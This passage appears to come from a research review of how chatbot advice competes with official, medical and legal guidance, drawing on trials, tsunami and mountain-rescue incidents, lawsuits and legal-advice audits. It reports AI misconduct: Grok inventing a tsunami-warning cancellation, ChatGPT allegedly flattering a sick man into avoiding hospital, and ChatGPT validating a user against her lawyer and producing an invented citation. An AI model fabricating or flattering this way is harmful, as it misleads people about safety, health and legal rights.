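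Breda and colleagues measured the chatbot's diagnosis, not what the person concluded from it or did next, and every participant used a chatbot. Their trial is good evidence that a chatbot can reduce the loss from incomplete messages by asking questions. It doesn't show whether people would then pick out the right suggestion, which is where the Oxford participants lost the most. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that 130 people preferred a chatbot that asked for missing context, but this measured their opinions. To learn whether newer models help people decide, researchers would need to repeat the Oxford design with those models, including its control group.

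### The Chinese hospital experiment

Unlike the Oxford participants, the patients in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) saw a doctor after using a chatbot, and could agree or disagree with that doctor. For a month from 2 June 2025, the researchers worked with a large public hospital in Sichuan, where an outpatient visit lasts about nine minutes.

Chen and colleagues randomly selected 117 of the 179 doctors who saw outpatients during the experiment. When a patient booked online with one of these doctors, they had a 50% chance of receiving a link to a medical chatbot, usually about a day before the visit. Patients made 5,828 visits with a link and 5,838 without one. The other 62 doctors saw no patients with links, so the researchers could check whether doctors who met chatbot users started treating all their patients differently. They found no sign of this.

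When the chatbot mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned medicines in 11.4% of their messages, while the chatbot discussed them in 58.9% of its replies.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a bad drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary test probably wouldn't. They gave the patients' opening messages to six other models, which also recommended tests much more freely than medicines. But the rate at which those models recommended medicines without caution ranged from 10% to 56%. This range suggests that developers' choices matter, though it doesn't prove that fear of liability explains them.

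The consultations changed in the same direction. Patients with a link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription and 2.7 points more likely to have a test. Total spending did not change significantly.

| Outcome | Average across visits | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −26.7 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 points | −12.9 points |
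| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points | −8.9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16.1 points |

### From the effect of an offer to the effect of use

The two columns of effects differ because most patients ignored the link. Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%).

The fair comparison, called the intent-to-treat effect, is between everyone who was offered the chatbot and everyone who wasn't, because chance alone determined who got the offer. Comparing the 998 visits where patients used the chatbot with the rest would be misleading. Users were younger than non-users and more likely to be men, employed and on their first visit, so their doctors might have prescribed differently even without the chatbot.

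The effect on users can be worked out from this if the offer changed nothing for people who ignored it. A drop of 4.6 points across 5,828 visits is about 268 fewer visits ending in a prescription. If none of that drop came from the 4,830 visits without chatbot use, all of it came from the 998 visits with it, and 268 ÷ 998 is about 27%. The general formula is:

Effect of offering = (share who use it × effect on users) + (share who don't × effect on non-users)

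If the last term is zero, the effect on users is 4.6 ÷ 0.171, or about 27 points, with a statistical uncertainty range of roughly 19 to 34 points.

The assumption about non-users is plausible but may not be exactly true. The hospital also sent a message encouraging patients to try the chatbot, and some who didn't may have asked a different AI or thought harder about their visit. If the offer lowered prescribing by one point among non-users, the effect on users would fall to about 22 points.

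There are other reasons to suspect that 27 points is too high. More than 80% of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply, which is little contact for such a large change. The estimated 12.9-point fall in prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine is even harder to explain. The chatbot mentioned traditional Chinese medicine in about 131 replies, so in at most 14% of the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed. Nearly every one of those conversations would have had to prevent a prescription, unless the chatbot's general warnings about medicines had much the same effect. The margin of error runs from about 5 to 21 points, so the true fall may be smaller. The 4.6-point effect of the offer is more reliable because it doesn't depend on any assumption about non-users.

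A hospital deciding whether to send every patient a link needs the 4.6-point figure, because the 27-point estimate is for people who choose to use a chatbot when offered one. Others might react differently.

The same distinction applies to disasters. If 5% of a town's residents asked a chatbot about an evacuation order and a quarter of them changed their decision because of its answer, the town's evacuation rate would move by at most 1.25 percentage points. Officials might not notice, even though the chatbot had strongly influenced the people who used it.

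### What happened to the doctor's authority

This experiment is the closest randomized evidence that a chatbot can weaken an authority's influence. It involved real patients and the doctors responsible for their care, and patients were randomly chosen to be offered a chatbot. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients who had been offered it intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. Adjusting for differences between patients and doctors reduced the gap to 4.1 percentage points. Patients offered the chatbot also rated communication with the doctor as less smooth.

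The survey evidence is weak, however. Only 13% of patients responded, and the rate was lower among those offered the chatbot, so the respondents in each group may have differed in other ways. The hospital's records show no meaningful difference in whether patients turned up, bought the medicines prescribed or completed the tests ordered. The lower compliance therefore appears only in what some patients said they intended to do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier studies, found that people in experiments intended to follow chatbots less than doctors, but that this evidence also rested largely on intentions.

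The stronger evidence is that doctors made different decisions for patients with chatbot access. The effects were larger among doctors who considered patients' outside knowledge very helpful. Of the chatbot users who answered the survey, 80.6% said they had told the doctor about the chatbot. This looks more like patients influencing a doctor's judgement than defying it, but an evacuation siren gives residents no similar chance to discuss the order.

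These visits were also routine. Patients had booked about a day ahead, so they had time to read and reflect. They got the chatbot's advice before hearing from the doctor, whereas in a disaster the official warning often comes first and people then look for more information before acting, which is called milling. The chatbot's interface also displayed a reminder that a doctor should make the decisions, which may have limited its influence.

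Lower compliance could be good or bad for patients. Researchers have documented overuse of antibiotics in China, and a patient who skips an unnecessary course avoids its side effects, but another might refuse a drug they need. Chen and colleagues found slightly fewer return visits within two weeks among patients with access to the chatbot, but the result was only marginally significant, and those patients may have felt less need to come back without being healthier. Without knowing which prescriptions were appropriate, nobody can tell how much of the drop in compliance came from relying too much on the chatbot and how much from catching doctors' mistakes.

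### Whether people follow personal advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked people whether they had done what a chatbot recommended. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 UK adults, who each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. The eight groups differed in whether the chatbot had personal information about the user and in its instructions, such as whether to give specific advice.

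Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Access to personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Among people who had talked about health, 73.0% reported following the advice.

People did not seem to become more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following advice that the researchers' software had rated as high-stakes, and 62% did so when they considered their problem very severe. Luettgau and colleagues regard this as a sign of poor calibration. It could be, but following high-stakes advice is sensible if the advice is good, and the study didn't vary the quality of the advice. A filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

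The advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with talking about hobbies. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported feeling better, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. This may be because motivated people are more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

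The 75.6% figure is self-reported, and participants may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. The hobby group's 59.5% suggests that people fairly easily say they followed advice. A 20-minute conversation can also contain many suggestions, so someone might report following the advice after acting on just one easy suggestion. No group received advice from a doctor or a friend, so the study can't show whether people follow chatbots' advice more readily than humans' advice.

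*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no such influence in an experiment with real money. Participants decided on a charitable donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

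### Why people ignored some advice and followed other advice

Participants in the Oxford trial left out correct suggestions from the chatbot, while those in the study by Luettgau and colleagues mostly reported following the chatbot's advice. Much of the difference comes from how the studies defined success. The Oxford participants had to find a right answer among several suggestions, most of them wrong. Luettgau's participants only had to act on advice about a problem they had chosen themselves, and no one checked whether it was the best advice they had received.

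The Chinese experiment shows that people can also carry a chatbot's bias into a real decision. Patients had little way to judge whether its warnings about medicines applied to them, but prescribing still moved in the direction of the warnings. None of the three experiments deliberately gave people bad advice, so they can't show how often people would follow it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications, which suggests that they notice some weaknesses. But a wrong answer about chest pain can come with a plausible explanation, and most people lack the medical knowledge to spot the mistake.

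The form of the answer may therefore matter as much as people's general trust in chatbots. A reply that lists several possible causes of chest pain leaves the user to choose among them, which the Oxford participants did badly. A single instruction to call an ambulance, or to rest at home, is easier to act on, whether it is right or wrong.

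## Recorded incidents in disasters, the outdoors and medical emergencies

Researchers can't give dangerous advice to someone who is seriously ill or fleeing a flood, so evidence of what happens when a chatbot is wrong in a real emergency comes from incidents that happened to be recorded in news reports, sheriffs' statements, lawsuits and medical journals. The best of these records include the chatbot's exact words and the official instruction, but the weakest contain only someone's recollection that an AI reassured them.

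### The Pacific tsunami of July 2025

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula at 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time on 29 July 2025. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's (2025) messages from Honolulu give the official position for the rest of the day.

| Hawaii time | Official message |
|---|---|
| 1:33 p.m. | Tsunami watch while the Center investigates |
| 2:43 p.m. | Tsunami warning for all the islands, with the first wave expected at 7:17 p.m. |
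| 3:51 p.m. | Warning continues |
| 5:10 and 6:39 p.m. | Warning continues |
| 8:00 p.m. | Waves are reaching Hawaii, warning continues |
| 9:27 p.m. | Warning continues, with a wave of 5.7 feet measured on Maui |
| 10:38 p.m. | Downgrade from a warning to an advisory |

That evening the chatbot Grok, which answers users publicly on the social media site X, wrote that the Center had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3:23 p.m. "after data showed no significant waves. No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe." According to SFGate, Grok made this false claim repeatedly and cited its sources incorrectly. The Center sent no message at 3:23. It had issued the warning 40 minutes before then, and it kept the warning in force in its next message, 28 minutes after. The first wave was still almost four hours away at 3:23, so the lack of impacts by then was not evidence that Hawaii was safe.

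Four minutes after one of these replies, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska. Two people who asked minutes apart could therefore have made opposite decisions.

X did not respond to SFGate, and there is no public explanation of the error. Grok may have lacked access to live alerts, like the assistant in Fadurudeen's tests, but unlike that assistant, it invented a cancellation and gave a time for it.

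There is less evidence about Google's AI summaries. SFGate reported complaints from social media users that the summaries gave inaccurate information about warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic, who called a summary "dangerously wrong", had made it appear by adding "+ai" to the search. These complaints are reason to suspect a problem, but they don't show how many ordinary searchers saw a wrong answer.

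Nobody is known to have come to harm by relying on either company's answers. Businger, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaiʻi, wrote afterwards that there were no reports of casualties or major damage. However, anyone who stayed on the shore because of Grok would have been hard to find, since the waves were modest and that person would probably have been unhurt and had no reason to tell anyone. Sirens also sounded about once an hour until roughly 6:45 p.m., which may have led people to doubt a reply that the danger was over.

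Honolulu's main recorded problem was that too many people evacuated. The city's review of its response, described in *Hawaiʻi Tsunami Panic* (Angarone, 2026), cites an early estimate that 92% of vehicle traffic on Oʻahu during the traffic jam was unnecessary. The review found that the city's maps had confused many people by showing two evacuation zones, one for ordinary tsunamis and a larger one for extreme tsunamis. It recommended that people near the coast use the upper floors of tall buildings where they could. A city official nevertheless said in Hawaii Public Radio's *New report lays out highs and lows of Honolulu tsunami response* (2026) that the evacuation had worked, because it got people out of danger quickly.

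A driver outside the zone who believed Grok and stayed put would have done what the city wanted, but for a false reason. Grok would have given the same answer to a driver inside the zone. Both drivers needed a reply based on the right map.

Businger argues that the official response was too broad, because sirens and evacuations covered the whole state while the south shores saw no discernible waves. The Center's readings don't quite support this. Its 9:27 p.m. message lists a 1.1-foot wave at Honolulu, which is on a south shore, and it warned that all shores were at risk. Even if official guidance is too cautious, that doesn't make a chatbot's "Hawaii is safe" a reasonable alternative.

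The tsunami errors are easy to check because Grok answers in public. Other users saw the replies, objected to them and saved screenshots. Anyone can compare them with the Center's log. If ChatGPT had given the same answer in a private conversation, probably only the person who asked would have seen it.

This makes similar conflicts in later disasters hard to find. *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026) reports that rumours now spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up, which slows relief and puts lives at risk. Chatbots may repeat some of those rumours, but people also get them from each other and from faked images. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) reports that AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views during the 2025 tsunami. Showing that a chatbot contradicted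 an evacuation order in a 2026 storm, fire, flood or earthquake would require the reply, the time it appeared and the order then in force.

### Rescues in the mountains

On Saturday 29 August 2026, three college students set out to climb Mount Shasta, a volcano in northern California. According to the local sheriff's account in *Rangers Warn Hikers to Stop Using AI to Plan Wilderness Trips* (Barmann, 2026), the three novices had used Google's Gemini to plan their route and decide what to pack. They camped at about 8,400 feet and left for the summit at 3 a.m. on Sunday, but did not reach it until around 7 p.m. Rangers rescued them on Monday.

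An hour into the descent, they phoned the sheriff's dispatchers for directions. They still strayed into a canyon in the dark. One of them fell and hurt his knee, and they spent the night there. The sheriff's office called their reliance on Gemini "a critical misstep" because Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed.

The standard advice is to turn around by noon, no matter how close the summit is. The students' plan fitted this rule, since an eight-hour climb starting at 3 a.m. would have ended at 11 a.m. The more dangerous decision was to keep climbing for hours after noon, and they were still going up at dinner time. Gemini's packing advice doesn't explain that decision, and neither the sheriff nor the rangers attributed it to Gemini. It is unclear whether the students knew the noon rule. The packing advice probably left them worse off once the plan had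 failed.

Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, gave them some credit. "I think they kind of turned their brains off," he told Peterson (2026), in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, but he also pointed out that they had at least tried to prepare, unlike plenty of other visitors. Peterson's article, in the magazine *High Country News*, gathers several similar cases:

- A woman camped near a "No Camping" sign on Mount Shasta and insisted that she was allowed to, because AI had told her so.
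- A man at a trailhead carried an AI-generated map that put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain.
- A helicopter crew in British Columbia rescued a 16-year-old from a ledge on Crown Mountain. He had used Claude to help plan his trip.

The campsite case is the clearest example of someone setting a chatbot against an authority, since the official instruction was on a sign beside the tent. But it wasn't an emergency, and no harm followed. The Crown Mountain case is much less clear, because the teenager later said he had also used Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails. News stories about Claude's role spread across Canada and the United States, whereas a rescue involving only a map and a hiking app would have received far less attention.

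The rangers and the sheriff used the Shasta rescue to warn other hikers against relying on AI for trip planning. Meyers objects that its answers are "not always correct", particularly about whether a person can do a route. A chatbot can describe a route without knowing how fit the hiker is, and these three hikers overestimated their fitness.

Rescue figures don't yet show an effect from AI use. Meyers' office averages about a dozen rescues a year, and he expected 2026 to be typical. With numbers that small, the total often varies by three or four by chance, so AI could cause several extra rescues without anyone noticing. Peterson also reports that search and rescue calls in Wyoming fell from 466 in 2025 to 312 so far in 2026, but the 2026 count is missing more than two months. At the same pace, the year would end with about 385 calls, still below 2025 but slightly above the 377 in 2024. The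 share of visitors to Wyoming's Grand Teton National Park who reported using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. A large effect on rescues would probably have started to show, but a small one could easily remain hidden.

### The Florida pulmonary embolism lawsuit

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him to stay at home with symptoms of an illness that nearly killed him. His lawyers quote many of the chatbot's replies in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). The complaint gives only his side of the case, before any court has tested it.

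Winters became dizzy while preaching on 8 June 2025 and had to stop the service. Paramedics examined him and told him his condition appeared stable. At home he described the episode to ChatGPT, which replied that he should "take it easy". He spent most of the next few weeks in a recliner because moving around made him feel faint.

On 10 June, too dizzy to stand, he sent ChatGPT a photograph taken from the floor. The lawyers allege that it explained how he could get back to his chair but didn't tell him to seek urgent care. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". It also suggested that his condition wouldn't count as serious until he had another eight to ten episodes.

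Hours before he collapsed, Winters asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it described the tenderness as "not something dangerous". On the morning of 13 July he called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath. Hospital staff found massive blood clots in both lungs.

The lawyers also quote hospital records, which are stronger evidence than Winters' own account, although the lawyers chose the excerpts. ChatGPT had diagnosed dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control things like blood pressure, but one doctor wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia". According to the complaint, doctors thought a lack of movement had caused the embolism, and that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms.

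These two medical opinions support different versions of the claim. If weeks in a recliner caused the clots, ChatGPT's advice to rest may have helped make him ill. If small clots were already making him dizzy in early June, resting afterwards can't have caused them. The more serious failure would then be the advice to stay away from hospital, where doctors might have found the clots in time.

In either case, his lawyers have to show that he would have acted differently without ChatGPT. His family and church were urging him to see a doctor, so he would plausibly have gone eventually. But he was frustrated with doctors, who he felt had largely dismissed his symptoms since 2022, and his dizziness would have kept him fairly still whatever ChatGPT advised.

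It is also hard to call this a case of overriding official guidance, at least before the embolism. The only professional assessment the lawyers describe from those weeks came from the paramedics, and it was also reassuring. On 14 July, the day after the embolism, ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to recover at home instead of attending the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended, but the worst harm had already happened.

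Part of Winters' account in CBS News' *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026) relies on his memory. He recalled ChatGPT telling him, probably more than once, that an emergency room would run the usual tests and send him home. The full chat history could show whether it did.

The history could also test the complaint's more general claim that ChatGPT reminded Winters to consult a healthcare provider less often as he used it more. It gave him that advice in October 2024, in reply to a question about a numb thigh. His lawyers include their own chart of the alleged decline. If the lawyers are right, most of the triage tests described earlier would miss the problem, because they send one message and score one reply.

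OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. He added, in Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger challenge. OpenAI had rolled back an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, the model Winters used, too agreeable and flattering. It retired the model in February 2026. Neither step shows what caused Winters' illness.

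The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes this as reportedly the first lawsuit over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as medical advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that a college student's family had sued OpenAI two months earlier, alleging that the student died of an overdose after following ChatGPT's advice on mixing drugs.

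### A delayed diagnosis in Switzerland

In the case report *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024) describe a 63-year-old man who came to their Swiss hospital after several episodes of double vision. A transient ischaemic attack (TIA) is a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. The symptoms pass, but the risk of a full stroke is high, especially in the next 48 hours.

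The man had a catheter ablation, a procedure to correct an irregular heartbeat, four days before he arrived at the hospital. When he first saw double, he contacted the doctor who performed it. The doctor thought the double vision was a harmless after-effect, but told him to contact a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it came back.

The man's symptoms came back. He already suspected a stroke, but he hoped ChatGPT would give him a milder explanation that would save him a trip for medical care. He asked, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" ChatGPT replied that it was possible and usually temporary, and that he should tell his doctor. He stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance.

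The doctors diagnosed a TIA. Brain scans showed no sign of a new stroke, his symptoms cleared completely, and he went home after two days. He had faced a day of avoidable risk but suffered no lasting injury.

In this case, the man had received the right official instruction and understood at least part of it, but did something else after reading ChatGPT's answer. The answer appealed to him partly because he found it clearer than the doctors' explanation. He later described their explanation as "partly incomprehensible" and ChatGPT's answer as a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment".

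But the title's phrase "caused by ChatGPT" overstates the chatbot's role. The reply advised him to tell his doctor, advice he apparently ignored. He was also seeking reassurance, and his doctor had already given him some. Saenger and colleagues suggest that he asked nothing further because he felt relieved.

People delayed seeking help for TIAs long before they could ask a chatbot. *Patient delay in TIA* (Dolmans, Hoes and colleagues, 2018) found nine studies that measured such delays. *A Cross-Sectional Study of Individuals Seeking Information on Transient Ischemic Attack* notes that most people who have a TIA don't seek urgent care. Seven of the patients interviewed for *Delay in Seeking Medical Help following Transient Ischemic Attack* had recognized or suspected a TIA, but four of them still put off getting help. One waited because she could still speak, and went to hospital only when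 she couldn't write in her diary. The Swiss patient might well have delayed even without a chatbot.

### When a chatbot gives the right advice

Saenger and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, "I have visual disturbances after catheter ablation. Could this be a stroke?" This time it replied that it could be, and advised seeking care without delay. If the patient had mentioned his worry about a stroke and followed this reply, he might have reached hospital a day earlier. Narrow questions caused the same problem in the Oxford trial. The patient used GPT-3.5, which is much older than current models, so the exact replies are out of date.

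When a chatbot rightly sends someone to hospital, the case is less likely to be recorded. The patient is treated in time, so there is no delay for a doctor to explain and no injury to sue over. The medical notes may never mention the chatbot unless somebody asks why the patient came in. Similarly, Grok's correct reply about Hawaii's evacuations could have persuaded someone to leave, but a person leaving on time is unlikely to be reported.

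Benefit is also hard to prove. A patient may credit ChatGPT for a hospital visit that a spouse would have insisted on anyway. A convincing case would need the saved conversation, a diagnosis that confirmed the urgency, and good evidence that the patient had planned to stay at home. The case would be strongest if a doctor had wrongly reassured the patient and the chatbot's answer led to a second opinion. Because harms and benefits leave such different evidence, comparing the number of published cases of each would be a poor way to judge which is more common.

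### What incident records can and cannot establish

Few of these records contain everything needed to establish that someone overrode official guidance.

| Incident | Official advice the person had | Record of the chatbot's words | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii tsunami | Sirens and phone alerts | Public posts | Unknown |
| Mount Shasta climb | Turn around by noon, if they knew the rule | The climbers' account to rangers | Packed too little and climbed past noon |
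| Mount Shasta campsite | "No Camping" sign | The camper's account | Camped anyway |
| Winters, before the embolism | Paramedics' view that he seemed stable | Chat history quoted by his lawyers | Stayed at home |
| Swiss TIA | Seek care if the symptom returns | Chat excerpt in a medical journal | Stayed at home for about 24 hours |

The Swiss case is the only emergency with all the necessary evidence, and even there the chatbot's reply partly agreed with the doctor.

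One good record is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The Hawaii case shows that a widely used chatbot can invent the cancellation of a warning that is still in effect. Some records also help show how a failure happens. In the Swiss case, changing the question changed the answer, which suggests that the wording was part of the cause. Grok's error is certain, but its cause is unknown.

Incident records can't show how often failures happen, because nobody knows how many go unrecorded. According to Reuters, OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. Counting one use per person per day, that is about 14.6 billion uses a year. If one in 10 million led to a dangerous delay, there would be about 1,460 such delays a year, and if one in a billion did, about 15. A few lawsuits and case reports are compatible with either rate.

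A single case also cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Hospitals could learn more by asking every patient with a suspected TIA whether they had consulted a chatbot before coming in, then comparing those who came promptly with those who waited. If, for example, 30 of 100 late arrivals had asked a chatbot, compared with 15 of 100 prompt ones, that would be a warning sign but would not prove that chatbots cause delay. People who are already reluctant to go to hospital, like the Swiss patient, may be the most likely to ask a chatbot whether they need to.

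## Legal advice: court records and accuracy tests

In a legal emergency, one mistake can have permanent consequences. A tenant who misses the deadline on an eviction notice can lose their home before a judge has heard their side. A person under arrest can't take back what they told the police. The authorities may deport an immigration detainee before a court has reviewed the case. Someone under a protective order that forbids contact with another person may commit a crime by answering that person's text message. In these situations, official guidance usually comes from the notice, the order or a lawyer.

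Asking a chatbot for legal advice can itself do lasting harm. Conversations with a lawyer are normally privileged, so the other side can't demand to see them. Hahm reports that a federal judge concluded a defendant in a securities case could not claim this protection for his conversations with Claude. Someone who describes a fight to a chatbot and asks whether to talk to the police may be creating evidence.

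Researchers have barely studied the use of chatbots for legal advice in emergencies. Most of the evidence on chatbots and the law concerns civil disputes that last months or years, where people have time to check an answer or get a second opinion.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, used records of more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases to see whether more people had begun representing themselves since ChatGPT appeared. They left out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. From 2005 to 2022, people without lawyers accounted for about 11% of cases, or 23,210 a year on average. In 2025 the share was 16.8%, or 41,490 cases. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a count of 29,323 for 2026 by May, which would put the year on course for another record.

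Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 66 of the 800 from 2023 to early 2026, with the share reaching 18% in early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers, so these figures don't measure what share of self-represented people use AI.

Shah and Levy find the increase hard to explain without AI because it appeared in nearly every state and mostly in simpler kinds of case, such as civil rights and foreclosure, but they don't claim that AI caused it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that household debt and weaker federal enforcement could also have driven people to court without a lawyer. It reports that self-represented filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, around the Great Recession, while MLex's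 *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Both figures are well below the recent increase of 79% over the earlier average, so hardship is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Another objection in the Georgetown response is that the detector may be unreliable, since such software can fail on unfamiliar kinds of writing. The detector wrongly flagged one in 800 older complaints, which largely answers the concern that it flags human writing, but it could still miss AI text that someone has reworded.

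The increase came almost entirely from people who chose to sue. Self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while self-represented defendants fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Tenants fighting evictions are defendants, but usually in state or local courts, which handle over 90% of civil litigation and which Shah and Levy's data don't cover. The study therefore can't show whether more people are using chatbots to fight evictions. There is also little sign that people are abandoning their lawyers, because the number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly constant.

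### Whether people prefer a chatbot's advice to a lawyer's

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 UK adults. ChatGPT and specialist lawyers answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. In the first two experiments, people rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

| Average confidence in acting on the advice | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
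|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source named, first experiment | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People felt more confident in ChatGPT's advice when they didn't know who had written it, but the difference was small. In the third experiment, they were only slightly better than chance at telling ChatGPT's advice from a lawyer's. Given one answer of each kind, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

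The bottom row is the closest to real life, because people who ask ChatGPT a question know where the answer came from. The gap in that row could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people would choose a chatbot over their own lawyer. It suggests that knowing the source was a chatbot didn't put participants off. But the participants weren't acting on the advice, and the lawyers were writing short answers to strangers and couldn't ask them questions.

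Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct. In one example they published, a person wrote that the council had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that its colour and material matter only in special cases, such as in a conservation area. If the lawyer was right, ChatGPT was too quick to advise accepting an official decision that the person might have been able to challenge.

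### Answers that depend on place and date

Legal deadlines and remedies vary by state and change over time. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. A bad answer states one deadline as though it applied everywhere, while a better one explains that the deadline depends on the location, the lease, the date of the notice and which court or agency is involved. Even that doesn't tell the tenant what the deadline is, so in an emergency the chatbot would also have to ask for those facts.

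*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) includes yes-or-no questions about each state's eviction law. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) scores advice about leases partly on whether it applies the law of the right place and recognizes missing facts that could change the answer. Checking which law was applied matters because an answer can reach the right conclusion from the wrong state's law, and the same reasoning could produce wrong advice for another tenant.

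Legal information can also go out of date. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 test of legal research tools, describes a tool that misreported an article it cited on gun rights. According to the article, an appeals court had ruled that the federal ban on gun possession by people under domestic violence restraining orders was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, soon after the test appeared. After that, even an accurate summary of the article would have been out of date, and someone who followed it could have committed a crime.

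*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal help into three-message conversations and ran them through 23 models. The cases covered immigration, foreclosure, bankruptcy, family law and personal injury. In the United States, anyone may explain the law in general, but usually only a licensed lawyer may apply it to someone's situation. By this standard, 58.4% of the replies contained legal advice. This percentage doesn't measure errors, because unlicensed advice can still be right.

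The best evidence on the quality of chatbots' legal advice comes from four attorneys who each read ten conversations. When a homeowner asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested strategies such as filing for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy can halt a sale, but the reviewing attorney would first have asked about the homeowner's finances. The homeowner might have qualified for an alternative to foreclosure, or needed only enough time to sell the house for more money.

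The immigration attorney warned that the chatbots' lists of documents were incomplete, so officials might reject an application that relied on them. One chatbot also asked about visa violations and arrests, although lawyer-client privilege wouldn't protect the answers. Some of the steps the chatbots suggested could have made migrants more visible to the officials trying to deport them.

Forty conversations are too few to estimate an error rate. The attorneys had also read the original court cases and seen the researchers' labels, which may have primed them to look for harm. They judged the chatbots against good legal practice, which many people in these situations can't afford.

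Most replies (81.0%) suggested a lawyer or legal aid, but the typical model's rate fell by 12.6 percentage points from the first message to the second. Repeating the suggestion is less necessary once a chatbot has made it, but a frightened person may need the reminder most after several messages of confident advice. Escher and colleagues also report that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, though that trend could be due to chance.

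### Following a chatbot against a lawyer or a court

The clearest reported case of someone following a chatbot against their own lawyer's advice comes from a lawsuit that the insurer Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024, and the court permanently dismissed her case. When she asked her lawyer a year later about challenging the settlement, he replied that she had signed away any further claims and that the case was closed.

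*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports the insurer's allegation that she then uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT agreed that she had. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write a motion to reopen the case. She also filed a new lawsuit making the same claims, according to the National Law Review. Nippon Life counts more than 60 filings written by ChatGPT, including one with an invented citation.

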